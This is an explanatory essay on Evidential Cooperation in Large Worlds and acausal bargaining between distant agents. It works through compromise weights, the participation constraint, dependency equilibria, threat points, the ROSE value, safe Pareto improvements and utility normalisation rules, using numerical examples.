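Suppose three agents each have one unit to spend, with square-root returns. Two want forests and the third wants reefs. On their own, they produce 2 for forests and 1 for reefs. If all three give the two goals equal weight, each goal gets 2.12. But if one of the forest agents stays out while the other two still compromise, forests get 2.41. Other weights don't remove the incentive to stay out as long as reefs have any weight, because a forest agent that joins spends part of its unit on reefs, and the other two contribute the same amount to forests whether it joins or not.

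Oesterheld suggests that the gains from trade should be proportional to the resources that each value system's supporters invest. Otherwise, an agent with common values has little or no incentive to join. Attaching a weight to each member instead of each goal is a step in this direction. With all three agents in the compromise, forests then count twice as much as reefs and get 2.68, while reefs get 1.34. If one forest agent leaves and its weight is removed, the other two give the goals equal weight, and forests get 2.41. Joining is now better for forests by 0.27, but this works only if the others know, or can predict, who has left.

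Correlation can also deter free riding. If all three agents decide alike, a forest agent cannot stay out while the others join. If it refuses, they refuse too, and forests get 2 instead of 2.12, even with equal weights on the goals.

### If refusing is evidence about the others

An agent that follows evidential decision theory compares what it expects if it joins with what it expects if it refuses. This is Oesterheld's first alternative. The other candidates can be seen as special cases of it. In each, the agent is certain what the others will do if it refuses: they all refuse too, they do their worst, or they continue without it.

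Between these extremes, the result depends on how closely the decisions are correlated. In the example of A and B, suppose that when either party joins, the chance that the other joins rises by c. A party that refuses spends everything on its own goals. Let x be A's weight and y be B's, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If A joins, it produces 3x for itself and 3y for B. If B joins, it produces x for A and y for itself.

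By joining, A gives up 3 − 3x of what it could have produced for itself, and its chance of receiving x from B goes up by c. Joining is worthwhile if cx is at least 3 − 3x, or in other words if

(3 + c)x ≥ 3

B gives up 1 − y, and its chance of receiving 3y rises by c, so B's condition is

(1 + 3c)y ≥ 1

| Rise in the other's chance of joining (c) | Admissible ratios of A's weight to B's | What B gets if both join |
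|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 to 3.87 | 2.65 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 to 3.09 | 2.40 to 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 to 2.29 | 2.06 to 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 1.88 to 1.96 | 1.88 to 1.82 |
| Below about 0.39 | none | |

The first row is the same as for the selfish fallback, because with perfect correlation a refusal by one party means that neither joins. As the correlation weakens, the range narrows from both ends, because a party that might help without getting help in return needs a larger reward if both join. At c = 0.5, B must receive at least 1.6 when both join, although it gets only 1 on its own. The weights that a market would produce, 1.73 to 1, are admissible at c = 0.5 but not at 0.4.

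Only the amount by which A's joining raises B's chance matters here, so a rise from 10% to 60% is equivalent to one from 40% to 90%. The *Appendix* to *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that this depends on additive separability. Alice gets 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. She is unsure whether her decision and Bob's are linked so that they always match.

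If she gets 4 for defecting while Bob cooperates, her payoffs are additively separable, because defecting gains her 1 whatever Bob does. She should cooperate if the chance of a link is above one third. If she gets 5 instead, the threshold is between one third and one half, depending on how likely Bob is to cooperate when there is no link.

Finnveden works through a similar case with money. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks that cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Alice therefore expects to gain only if the deal has Bob send more than $2, and Bob expects to gain only if it has him send less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, because each then expects to gain about 17 cents. With perfect correlation, any amount between $1 and $5 would benefit both.

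These calculations treat c as fixed, but it probably depends on the weights. For example, the beggar's choice of equal weights was little evidence that the millionaire would choose them too. This makes the problem circular, because the parties need c to find the admissible weights, but c depends on which weights they are considering.

Finnveden tries to avoid this problem by having agents choose a procedure instead of a particular deal. Each agent looks for a joint plan under which every agent expects to do better than by pursuing only its own goals. The plan should also be efficient, fair and easy for others to arrive at. Agents in very different situations could all follow this procedure, so one agent's decision to follow it may be good evidence that others will too.

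He acknowledges several problems. The agents have to guess at one another's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. And an agent that rejects the procedure could look for another cooperative procedure that suits it better, instead of going back to pursuing only its own goals. The comparison with refusing leaves that option out.

The conditional fallback also depends on the agent's decision theory. Oesterheld notes that agents with other decision theories would use their own kind of counterfactual instead of the evidential comparison. For a causal decision theorist, c is 0, and no weights are admissible in the example.

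### Helping a doubtful partner less

The table assumes that A and B both act on the same weights, which is efficient when each is sure the other will do so. When they aren't sure, they can help each other less.

B's joining raises the probability of A's help only by c, so that help gives B a reason to join only in proportion to c. If A and B maximise a weighted sum of their expected gains from joining, each should therefore multiply the other's weight by c when deciding how to spend its own resources. In Treutlein's model, which works in much the same way, doubting whether a certain kind of agent decides similarly has the same effect as believing that such agents are less common.

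Suppose c is 0.3, which is too low for any weights in the table, and the ratio of A's weight to B's is 1.5. With the discount, A spends about 4% of its resources on B's goals, and B spends about 17% on A's. A's expected gain from joining is 0.06 and B's is 0.09. If c is 0.1, both still gain, but by less than 0.01 each. Reducing c to a third reduces the gains to roughly a ninth, because each party gives less and also has less reason to expect anything in return.

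Some deal of this kind exists for any c above zero when returns follow a square root, because an agent gives up almost nothing to provide the first bit of help. With linear returns, every bit of help requires the same sacrifice, so a correlation that is too weak rules out cooperation completely.

### Many agents with the same goals

Finnveden's main example has linear returns. Alice wants as many paperclips as possible and Bob wants as many staples as possible. In Alice's world, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. In Bob's world, both cost $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up. Each thinks that cooperating makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

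Let l be what a party loses by cooperating and g what it gains if the other cooperates. Alice benefits if c times g_A is greater than l_A, and Bob benefits if c times g_B is greater than l_B. Either can scale their help up or down, which makes the deal better for one and worse for the other. Some scale suits both if

c² × (g_A/l_A) × (g_B/l_B) > 1

Here the left side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 6, or 0.06, so there is no deal.

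Now suppose the universe contains a huge number of agents like Alice and a huge number like Bob. Alice's choice is also evidence about the other paperclip makers, and her cooperation makes each of theirs 20 percentage points more likely. Her own world is a negligible part of the total. Nearly all the paperclips she expects to lose by cooperating are ones that other agents like her would have made. If c_AB is how much an A-type agent's cooperation raises the chance that a given B-type agent cooperates, and the other subscripts work in the same way, the condition becomes

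(c_AB/c_AA) × (c_BA/c_BB) × (g_A/l_A) × (g_B/l_B) > 1

The left side is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 6, or 1.5, and a deal is possible. The correlation between Alice and Bob hasn't changed. When there were only two of them, Alice's choice fully determined the loss but made Bob's help only 10 percentage points more likely. With many agents, her choice makes both the loss and the help only somewhat more likely.

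A game in Treutlein's paper shows the same effect of the number of players. Each player has one of two value systems, with equal probability. A cooperative action is worth 2 to every player. A selfish action is worth 3 to the player who takes it and to others with the same values, and nothing to the rest. If everyone cooperates, a player gets 2 from its own action and 2 from each of the others. If everyone is selfish, a player gets 3 from its own action and an average of 1.5 from each of the others. Selfishness is therefore better with one other player, by 4.5 to 4, but cooperation is better with ten others, by 22 to 18.

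The condition for many agents contains only ratios of correlations, so the same deals would be possible if Alice's influence on everyone were ten times weaker. The units of utility cancel because each party's gain is divided by its own loss. The numbers of agents on each side also cancel, because a lopsided deal can make up for unequal numbers. But the two sides have to agree on how many agents each side has, and Finnveden warns that they may not, since each may take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common.

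In the example with 9 units and 1, suppose there are as many agents like A as like B. The same two conditions apply, except that c is now the correlation with agents who have the other goals, divided by the correlation with agents who share one's own goals. If these correlations are 0.1 and 0.2, the admissible ratios are 1.66 to 2.29, as for c = 0.5. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, c falls to 1/3 and no shared weights are admissible, although neither correlation is weaker than before.

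Finnveden expects the product of the two correlation ratios to be below 1 in all reasonable situations, because agents are usually more correlated with those who resemble them, but he admits that he has no proof. An agent that follows evidential decision theory might still think it has more influence over the other side than over agents like itself, if it believes that many agents on the other side follow the theory and few agents like itself do. Its own ratio would then be above 1, but Finnveden expects the other side's ratio to be proportionally lower, because agents there would also doubt that they can influence those who don't follow the theory.

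Whether shared weights are worth discussing may depend on how far the product is below 1. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He concludes that this is a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide actions, at least those of humans and early AI systems. In the example, no shared weights are admissible if the correlation with like-valued agents is more than about 2.6 times the correlation with the others. With the discount, smaller deals would still be possible, but the gains would shrink quickly. Nobody has measured these correlations, and it isn't obvious how anyone could.

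### Dependency equilibria

Nash equilibrium doesn't help determine which compromises rational agents can reach, since under additive separability it allows only the selfish outcome. Treutlein turns instead to dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions, which represents what the agents believe about one another. If an agent takes some action with positive probability, its expected utility given that action must be at least as high as it is given any other. An agent's own choice can be evidence about what the others choose, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, where the agents' actions are independent.

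In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. Each player can then be certain that the other acts the same way, so cooperating is better. The same holds if the probability of joint defection is one in a million. If it is zero, we cannot calculate what defecting would be evidence of, because no player ever defects. Spohn's definition therefore treats certain cooperation as the limit of distributions in which every action has positive probability. Joint cooperation is then a dependency equilibrium. So is joint defection, since every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

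Many other outcomes are dependency equilibria. Spohn proved that in two-player games, any outcome at least as good for both players as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extends this to many players who are uncertain about one another's values and situations. The result resembles the "folk theorems" for repeated games, which show that players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that is good enough for all of them.

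For any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as the selfish one, the proof constructs beliefs that give no agent a reason to deviate. Each agent believes that the others will almost certainly play their parts in the outcome, but that if it deviates itself, they will all turn out to have pursued their own goals. An agent can therefore expect no more from deviating than the selfish outcome gives it.

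For A and B, this means every ratio of weights from 1.13 to 3.87 leads to a dependency equilibrium. Inefficient outcomes can be equilibria too. If A spends one unit on B's goals and B spends half a unit on A's, they get 3.54 and 1.71, which is better for both than (3, 1), although other divisions would be better still. Equilibrium reasoning therefore doesn't narrow the range of weights beyond what the participation constraint already does.

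The proof assumes that one agent's deviation is conclusive evidence that all the others have deviated (c = 1). If the agents' actual similarity supports only c = 0.5, beliefs consistent with this leave the range from 1.66 to 2.29. The evidence about correlation is what narrows the weights, and the definition of equilibrium does not specify that evidence. The proof also assumes that all agents share the same beliefs about how their actions depend on one another. Treutlein considers this too restrictive unless something, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, aligns their beliefs.

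His theorem also applies when agents expect others to respond to a deviation with something other than selfish behaviour. In the version of the example where agents can undo each other's goals, suppose A believes that if it refuses, B will spend its unit on harming A. A would then expect to get 2 by refusing. If B expects the same of A, equal weights lead to a dependency equilibrium in which A gets 2.83, which is less than the 3 it would get if both pursued their own goals.

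## Should the fallback include threats?

If A expects B to retaliate if it refuses a deal, A will settle for less than it could get on its own. B therefore has a reason to become an agent that retaliates, even though harming A doesn't advance B's goals. Game theorists call a fallback a threat point if the parties choose their fallback actions to improve their share of the eventual bargain.

### Nash's threat game

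Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where players can make threats. He assumes that the players can talk and that any agreement they reach is enforceable. First, each player commits to a threat, an action it will take if bargaining fails. Then, knowing the other's threat, each demands a certain utility. If some outcome satisfies both demands, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

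Once the players have chosen their threats, the fallback is fixed and they face an ordinary bargaining problem. Many pairs of demands are equilibria, because if one player demands 60% of the gains, the other can do no better than demand the remaining 40%. Nash selects the outcome now called the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the fallback. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) give this selection a more solid foundation by working out a suggestion that Nash made but didn't pursue.

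Players who know how the second stage will end can work backwards, each picking the threat that leads to the best bargain for itself, given the other's threat. At the threat point, neither can improve its bargain by switching threats. Nash showed that his two-player game has exactly one such point. Treutlein expects threat points to exist in his model of ECL too, but with more than two players there may be several.

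Suppose A has 9 units and B has 1. The Nash bargaining solution gives A 3.51 and B 1.92 when the fallback is the selfish one, (3, 1). Now suppose A can also lower B's utility by 1, which lowers its own by 0.1. If A commits to doing this when bargaining fails, the fallback moves to (2.9, 0) and the solution to (3.64, 1.65). A gains 0.13 from a threat that it never has to carry out. It would gain as long as carrying out the threat lowered its own utility by less than about 0.55.

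The threat also changes which weights are admissible. B's fallback is now 0, and B gets at least 0 at every ratio of A's weight to B's, so that ratio no longer has an upper limit.

B might be able to make threats too. In the version of the example where both can use their resources to undo each other's goals, A's best threat is to spend a quarter of its resources harming B, and B's is to spend three quarters of its resources harming A. These threats give a fallback of (1.73, −1).

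| What the parties can threaten | Fallback (A, B) | Admissible ratios of A's weight to B's | Ratio at the Nash solution | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 1.13 to 3.87 | 1.82 | 3.51 | 1.92 |
| A can harm B at a cost of 0.1 | (2.9, 0) | 1.05 and above | 2.21 | 3.64 | 1.65 |
| Both can spend resources on harm | (1.73, −1) | 0.48 and above | 1.73 | 3.46 | 2 |

When both parties can make threats, the bargain is almost the same as when neither can, and B does slightly better. But both would lose much more if they failed to agree.

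### A bargain worse than not cooperating

Threats can push a party below what it would get if everyone simply pursued their own goals. Treutlein's example is essentially a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 has an additional, harmful action. Each cell gives player 1's utility first.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 is selfish | Player 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 helps** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
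| **Player 1 is selfish** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players are selfish and the payoffs are (3, 3). With that as the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution would be (4, 4). But player 2 can do better by threatening harm. If player 1 is selfish, doing harm lowers player 1's payoff by 6 and player 2's by only 1. The fallback becomes (−3, 2), and neither player can improve its bargain by choosing a different threat.

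From this fallback, the solution is (2.5, 4.75). Player 1 always helps, while player 2 helps a quarter of the time and is otherwise selfish. Treutlein gives the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but these numbers are gains over the threat point. Player 1's actual payoff of 2.5 is less than the 3 it would get if neither cooperated.

Treutlein proves that such a bargain is still a dependency equilibrium. Player 1 accepts 2.5 because it believes that if it refused, player 2 would harm it, leaving it with at most −3.

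The general proof is similar. Suppose some party could do better by refusing the bargain, even while the others carried out their threats. It could have used this refusal as its threat, and the resulting bargain would have given it at least as much. So its original threat wasn't the best one, which contradicts the definition of a threat point.

The result shows that a threat-based compromise is possible among agents who reason evidentially, but it gives no reason to expect one, because (4, 4) is also a dependency equilibrium.

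### Why commitment can pay

Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, calls this a built-in implausibility, because once the victim has resisted, the threatener would do better to let the matter drop. The threatener therefore has to make the threat plausible enough for the victim to comply.

Suppose B holds out for 1.92 instead of accepting 1.65. If the worst that can happen is the selfish outcome, holding out is worthwhile when A has more than a 70% chance of giving way. If A is certain to harm B when A doesn't give way, that chance has to be above 86%. A can make this threat more credible by committing to it in advance. Schelling (1956) studied such tactics in *An Essay on Bargaining*, including their use in tacit bargaining, where adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour.

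Nash assumes that players are bound by their threats. But Mao (1993) points out in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* that players can, in principle, choose whether to commit. Abreu and Pearce find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games where players can sign contracts, but distant agents have neither contracts nor repeated encounters.

Agents that simulate one another could still detect commitments. If A's simulation of B shows that B will retaliate whatever A does, A might as well take this into account. Treutlein thinks threats might matter even in ECL, where agents can't observe one another, for the same reason that bargaining theory matters there. If agents all expect the outcome that real bargainers would reach, and real bargainers would use threats, the threat point could influence the compromise even if nobody made a threat.

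If agents benefit from making commitments, they may rush to make them, which is called a commitment race. For example, two drivers heading straight for each other each want to be the first to throw away the steering wheel, because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Agents in distant regions have no shared clock, so being first means committing before working out what the other will do. Each therefore has a reason to stop thinking early, which makes incompatible commitments more likely.

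### Refusing to give in

Treutlein argues that rational agents should not give in to coercion, so they should not use a threat their opponent has committed to as the fallback when they calculate their gains from trade. If A knows that B will ignore the threat, A has no reason to give up 0.1 to carry it out. Treutlein also doubts that humans can credibly commit to threats, and he expects threats to be even less relevant to ECL than to ordinary bargaining.

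An agent that always refuses splits it considers unfair loses beneficial trades when the other party honestly disagrees about what is fair. *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022) describes a more flexible policy, in which an agent always accepts fair splits and accepts unfair ones with a probability that falls as they become more unfair, so that the other side can never gain by proposing one. In an example Tom Shlomi gives in the comments, a fair deal would give both sides $10, but the other trader insists on a deal that gives them $15 and you $4. You should accept with a probability just below two thirds, so that the trader expects slightly less than $10.

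B could use this policy against A. If B thinks (3.51, 1.92) is fair and A demands (3.64, 1.65) under threat, B should accept with a probability just below 81%. A then expects no more than 3.51, so it gains nothing from the threat. But if A makes the threat anyway, B gets about 1.34 on average instead of the 1.65 it would get by giving in. The policy is worthwhile only if agents like A can predict and respond to it.

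Another commenter, Dagon, objects that committing to a fair split is only trying to win a commitment race, not avoiding one. If the other side has already committed to a different split, the trade is lost. Dagon also asks why an agent that can get better offers by being known to reject bad ones shouldn't hold out for more than a fair share.

Shlomi's reply rests partly on the kind of reasoning behind ECL. Suppose two similar reasoners are dividing $10. If one decides to accept nothing less than $8, this is evidence that the other has decided the same, so they will probably fail to agree. If one decides to insist on a fair split, this is evidence that the other has too, and those demands are compatible. Dagon doubts that the other side will usually be similar enough for this to work. This objection is weaker against ECL than against bargaining in general, since ECL already requires similar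 reasoning. But A and B are in different positions, so B's refusal to give in may be only weak evidence about whether A makes threats.

The policy also requires B to know A's utility function. If A exaggerates what it would lose under a fair deal, B may accept unfair terms too often. Shlomi admits that lying about utilities is a problem for any bargaining solution that picks efficient outcomes.

### Threats and offers

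An agent that refuses to give in to threats has to recognise them. Suppose A proposes to leave B's goals alone if B accepts a certain weight. If A would otherwise have no reason to interfere with B's goals, this is a threat. But if A's ordinary work damages B's goals as a side effect, A is offering to stop, which would be a real benefit to B. The payoffs could be the same in both cases.

Treutlein, citing Stuart Armstrong, points out that whether something counts as extortion or fair trade depends on what one takes to be the default outcome. A rule against giving in to threats therefore can't determine the fallback, because one needs a fallback to apply the rule. The philosopher David Gauthier, for example, excludes coercion from the baseline for bargaining, so he needs an independent account of what counts as coercion.

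Treutlein considers the selfish fallback a plausible default when utilities are additively separable. This fallback includes whatever an agent would do for its own goals and excludes anything it would do only to influence others. But this makes the fallback very sensitive to small differences in what agents want.

Suppose harming B would lower A's utility by only 0.001. A then has no reason to do it, so the selfish fallback is (3, 1) and the Nash bargaining solution gives B 1.92. If A instead gained 0.001 from the harm, the selfish fallback would be (3.001, 0) and B would get only 1.58. A could therefore improve its bargain by acquiring a slight preference for harming B, or by creating a successor that has one. Shlomi suggests bargaining with such a successor as though it had its creator's utility function, but this requires knowing the successor's history.

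### The ROSE value

Treutlein suggests looking at recent work on bargaining that resists threats, in particular the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which a writer known as Diffractor proposed in 2022. The ROSE value is easiest to understand when the parties can pay each other money. Suppose Bob has three possible actions and Alice can do nothing except pay him.

| Bob's action | Bob earns | Alice earns |
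|---|---|---|
| Work only for himself | $4 | $0 |
| Help Alice | $2 | $8 |
| Damage Alice's business | $3 | −$10 |

The ROSE value is an alternative to the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that the CoCo value depends on contests in which each side maximises its own utility minus the other's. For example, Bob would damage Alice's business in such a contest. The two would then move to the action with the highest combined payoff and split the $17 improvement evenly, leaving Bob with $11.50 and Alice with a loss of $1.50. If Bob couldn't do damage, he would get $7 and Alice $3.

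Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to make helping her as good for him as working for himself. She pays $2, so Bob ends up with $4 and Alice with $6. Bob's ability to damage her business makes no difference, because he would never use it if he were only maximising his own earnings.

Diffractor proves that in cases like this, where one party acts and the other can only pay, this is the only division that satisfies five conditions:

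- Both parties get at least their security levels.
- They waste nothing.
- Duplicating an action changes nothing.
- Bob never loses from having more actions.
- Giving Bob a costless way to destroy utility changes nothing.

When both parties have actions to choose from, the ROSE value averages over who goes first. The party that goes first picks its action and pays the other just enough to do what is best for them jointly. The other party can then propose an even better joint plan, guarantee the first party the same amount, and keep the rest. Suppose the first party also destroys $5 of the other's earnings, whatever the other does. The other then earns $5 less whether it follows the joint plan or works only for itself, so the payment needed to persuade it stays the same and the first party gains nothing. With more than two parties, the value averages over every possible order, and each party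 still gets at least its security level.

Without money, the compromise weights serve as exchange rates between the parties' utilities. Let M_A be the most A could get without pushing B below its fallback, and M_B the most B could get without doing this to A. When two parties have to agree on an outcome or else get their fallbacks, a ROSE outcome (x_A, x_B) is an efficient one with weights λ_A and λ_B for which

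λ_A(M_A − x_A) = λ_B(M_B − x_B)

If A and B bargain from the selfish fallback so that both have the same weighted shortfall from the most they could have demanded, A gets 3.49 and B gets 1.96. If A can give up 0.1 of its own utility to lower B's by 1, A gets 3.53 and B gets 1.88. The threat leaves B with 0.08 less, compared with 0.28 less under the Nash bargaining solution.

The difference is larger for more severe threats. If A could lower B's utility by 6 at the same cost, B would get only 0.71 under the Nash bargaining solution but still get 1.88 under ROSE. The efficient outcome that is best for A gives A 4 and B 0, so lowering B's fallback below 0 doesn't increase the most that A can demand.

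The ROSE value protects only partly against threats. Its guarantee covers harm that a party can inflict whatever the other does. A party can still gain from a conditional threat, which spoils the other's options except those that favour the threatener. Its gain depends on how much it would benefit from getting its way, not on how much harm it could do. There may also be several ROSE outcomes, and the parties would then have to choose among them. Diffractor could not prove that a ROSE outcome always exists when the parties can't pay each other.

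Resistance to threats can also leave a useful party with very little. Suppose a baker has made a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. Since throwing it away earns him nothing, he gets almost nothing for the loaf under the ROSE value, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar. To cover his costs, he would have to make a deal with Alice before baking.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties may also fail to agree about threats, with A insisting on one bargain and B on another. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to make such failures less costly without settling who was right. DiGiovanni and co-authors define them in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) for games where each player submits a computer program that can take the other's program into account. Let p be a pair of programs, U(p) the utilities that result, and f a rule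 that turns each pair of programs into another pair. The rule is a safe Pareto improvement if

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p

with at least one player doing strictly better for some p. The players don't need to know which programs they would otherwise have used, because neither does worse in any case. DiGiovanni and co-authors construct such rules through "renegotiation", in which the programs replace the outcome they would have reached with one that is at least as good for both.

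For example, suppose A's program demands 3.64 and B's demands 1.92. These demands are incompatible, so A's program would carry out its threat, and A and B would get (2.9, 0). With renegotiation, the programs can detect the incompatibility and switch to (3, 1), which is better for both parties. Renegotiation changes nothing when the demands are compatible, so no pair of programs does worse with it.

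The improvement is safe only if the programs otherwise stay the same. If B knows that A will no longer carry out the threat, B may write a program that demands more. As calculated above, holding out for 1.92 would then be worthwhile once the chance of A giving way reached 70%, instead of 86%. A may therefore agree to renegotiate only if it expects B to demand no more than B would if the threat were real.

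The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, hopes to use safe Pareto improvements to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. One advantage, in its view, is that they can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. But this also means that they don't protect B from the effect of a threat on the bargain. If A's threat would have persuaded B to accept 1.65, B still gets 1.65.

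Agents also may not adopt safe Pareto improvements. CLR warns that AI systems, or the humans overseeing them, might make commitments that rule out these improvements or weaken other parties' incentives to agree to them. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* adds that trying to prevent this could backfire, for instance by delaying commitments that would have supported such improvements.

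Programs that can read each other can check whether both are willing to renegotiate, but A and B can't do this in ECL. Each can still decide on its own not to carry out a threat, which would save A 0.1 and B 1 if they fail to agree. Neither would find out what the other had decided.

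## Which standard rules for choosing weights meet the participation constraint?

When A has 9 units and B has 1, any ratio of A's weight to B's from 1.13 to 3.87 is admissible under the selfish fallback. A and B can't discuss which ratio to use, so each needs a rule that the other is likely to think of too. Normalisation rules put everyone's utility function on a common scale and add up the results. Bargaining rules pick an outcome directly, and the compromise weights are the ones that select it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats bargaining rules as "collective" normalisations, because the scale they imply for one party also depends on the other parties.

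### Range normalisation

Range normalisation, which Oesterheld criticised with the example of the millionaire and the beggar, rescales every utility function to run from 0 to 1. A's and B's utilities both run from 0 to 4, so the rule gives them equal weights, and A gets less than it would alone.

The rule also fails in Oesterheld's cake game. With all the cake, player 1 would get a utility of 10, player 2 would get 12 and player 3 would get 6. Dividing each player's utilities by these numbers makes a strawberry cake worth most to player 2 (0.33) and a vanilla cake worth most to player 1 (0.2). Player 3 therefore gets nothing, although it would get a utility of 1 without a compromise.

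A compromise can fail the participation constraint even when the agents are equally powerful. In Oesterheld's example, one agent cares mostly about a state of the world that is rarely attainable, and the other only cares whether the world is in a "good" or a "bad" state. Suppose the first agent's utility is 1 in its favourite state and between 0 and 0.1 everywhere else, while the second's is 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. When the favourite state is out of reach, the most an action can do for the first agent is add 0.1 to the sum of utilities. An action that makes a good state 11 percentage points more likely adds more, so nearly every decision favours the second agent. Oesterheld concludes that the first agent may have no reason to accept the compromise.

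An agent that benefits from range normalisation could adopt it anyway and hope the losers will cooperate on other terms. Oesterheld thinks this would backfire, because an agent that uses such a trick to exclude others gets evidence that others are excluding it in similar ways.

### Variance normalisation

A utility function's best and worst values may come from very unusual outcomes. Variance normalisation uses all the outcomes instead. It divides each utility function by its standard deviation under a given probability distribution over outcomes, so that each has a variance of 1.

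Suppose the first agent's favourite state makes up 1% of outcomes, and the agent's utility in the rest is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Suppose also that half of all outcomes are good for the second agent. The standard deviations of their utilities are then about 0.1 and 0.5, so variance normalisation gives the first agent about five times as much weight, relative to the second, as range normalisation does.

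In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue that variance normalisation is the most plausible way to give an equal say to individuals, or to moral theories that a person is unsure about. As Treutlein describes the argument, the players submit utility functions as votes on what the group should do, and variance normalisation makes each player equally likely to change the group's choice if one knows very little about the options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by someone who worked with the three on the problem, is less enthusiastic and concedes that the search for a principled individual normalisation failed in a certain sense.

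To apply the rule to A and B, suppose that each agent divides its resources at random, with every split equally likely. A's utility then has the same distribution as B's, because a split that gives 70% to A's goals is as likely as one that gives 70% to B's. The rule therefore gives equal weights again, and A loses. The max-mean rule in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, which fixes the best and the average value of each utility function, gives equal weights for the same reason.

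The weights depend on the distribution. Suppose each agent gives the other a random share of its resources, between 0% and 10%. B's utility then varies much more than A's, because A has nine times as much to give and the first gifts are very productive. The ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 2.58. A gets 3.73 and B gets 1.44, so both gain. But all the outcomes in this distribution are close to the selfish fallback, and the argument about equal say gives no reason to concentrate on them.

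The same problem affects every rule that depends only on which combinations of utilities A and B can achieve together. Suppose that B had the 9 units and A had 1. The achievable combinations would be the same as before, since quarter circles of radius 3 and 1 add up to a quarter circle of radius 4 whoever contributes which. But the admissible ratios would run from 0.26 to 0.88 instead of from 1.13 to 3.87, and these ranges don't overlap. A rule that depends only on the achievable combinations must choose the same weights in both cases, so it violates the participation constraint in at least one of them.

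The participation constraint doesn't arise when weighing votes or moral theories, because voters and theories have no resources to withdraw. A voter who dislikes the result still has to live with it. An equal say is a reasonable aim in those cases, but in an acausal trade, A can decline to give B an equal say over A's own resources.

### Treutlein's example against variance normalisation

Treutlein rejects variance normalisation with an example in which player 1 can be selfish or helpful and player 2 can be selfish or harmful. Each cell gives player 1's utility first.

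| | Player 2 is selfish | Player 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is selfish** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **Player 1 helps** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

The fallback is (0, 0), because being selfish is better for each player whatever the other does. If all four outcomes are equally likely, player 1's average utility is −2 and player 2's is 1, and their utilities have the same variance. (Treutlein divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, but this makes no difference when the variances are equal.) The players should therefore maximise the plain sum of their utilities, which is highest when player 1 helps and player 2 is selfish. Player 1 then gets −1, which is worse than the 0 they would get by staying out.

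In this example, variance normalisation violates the participation constraint, but no other weights would have let both players gain. Player 2 cannot make player 1 better off than it is at the fallback, so the fallback is already efficient. If player 1's weight is more than three times player 2's, both players act selfishly and neither gains. Below that ratio, player 1 loses.

Treutlein's model excludes such cases by assuming that some outcome makes everyone better off. The example of A and B is stronger evidence against the rule, because many weights would benefit both parties and variance normalisation over random splits selects none of them.

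### Three bargaining rules

Oesterheld's response to these problems is to require that a compromise give every party the same expected gain. If all the gains are equal and positive, nobody has a reason to stay out, and the compromise is equally attractive to everyone. For A and B, an efficient outcome with equal gains has to satisfy

(3 + g)² + (1 + g)² = 16

The solution is g = 0.65, so A gets 3.65 and B gets 1.65. The weights that select this outcome have a ratio of 2.22.

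The result of equalizing gains depends on the units of utility. If B's utility function were multiplied by 100, a gain numerically equal to A's would be worth a hundredth as much to B. B would get 1.01 in the original units and A would get 3.87. Oesterheld acknowledges that the rule compares utilities between parties, but points out that a mistake does less harm here than in simply adding up utilities, because the wrong units change how much each party gains but everybody still gains something.

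That is true if the parties can trade off their gains smoothly. But if their only joint option is a project that yields 10 for one and 1 for the other, they can achieve equal gains only by abandoning it, which yields nothing for either.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids arbitrary units by measuring each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained. It picks the point on the Pareto frontier where these fractions are equal. If A must leave B with at least 1, A can get at most 3.87, a gain of 0.87. If B must leave A with at least 3, B can get at most 2.65, a gain of 1.65. The solution gives each party 57% of its maximum gain, so A gets 3.50 and B gets 1.94.

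Treutlein instead defines a party's maximum as the best it could get in any achievable outcome, even one that leaves others below their fallbacks. By that definition, A and B each have a maximum of 4, and the solution becomes (3.38, 2.14), with weights in the ratio 1.58. Both versions meet the participation constraint in this example, but agents who each adopted "the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution" might mean different versions.

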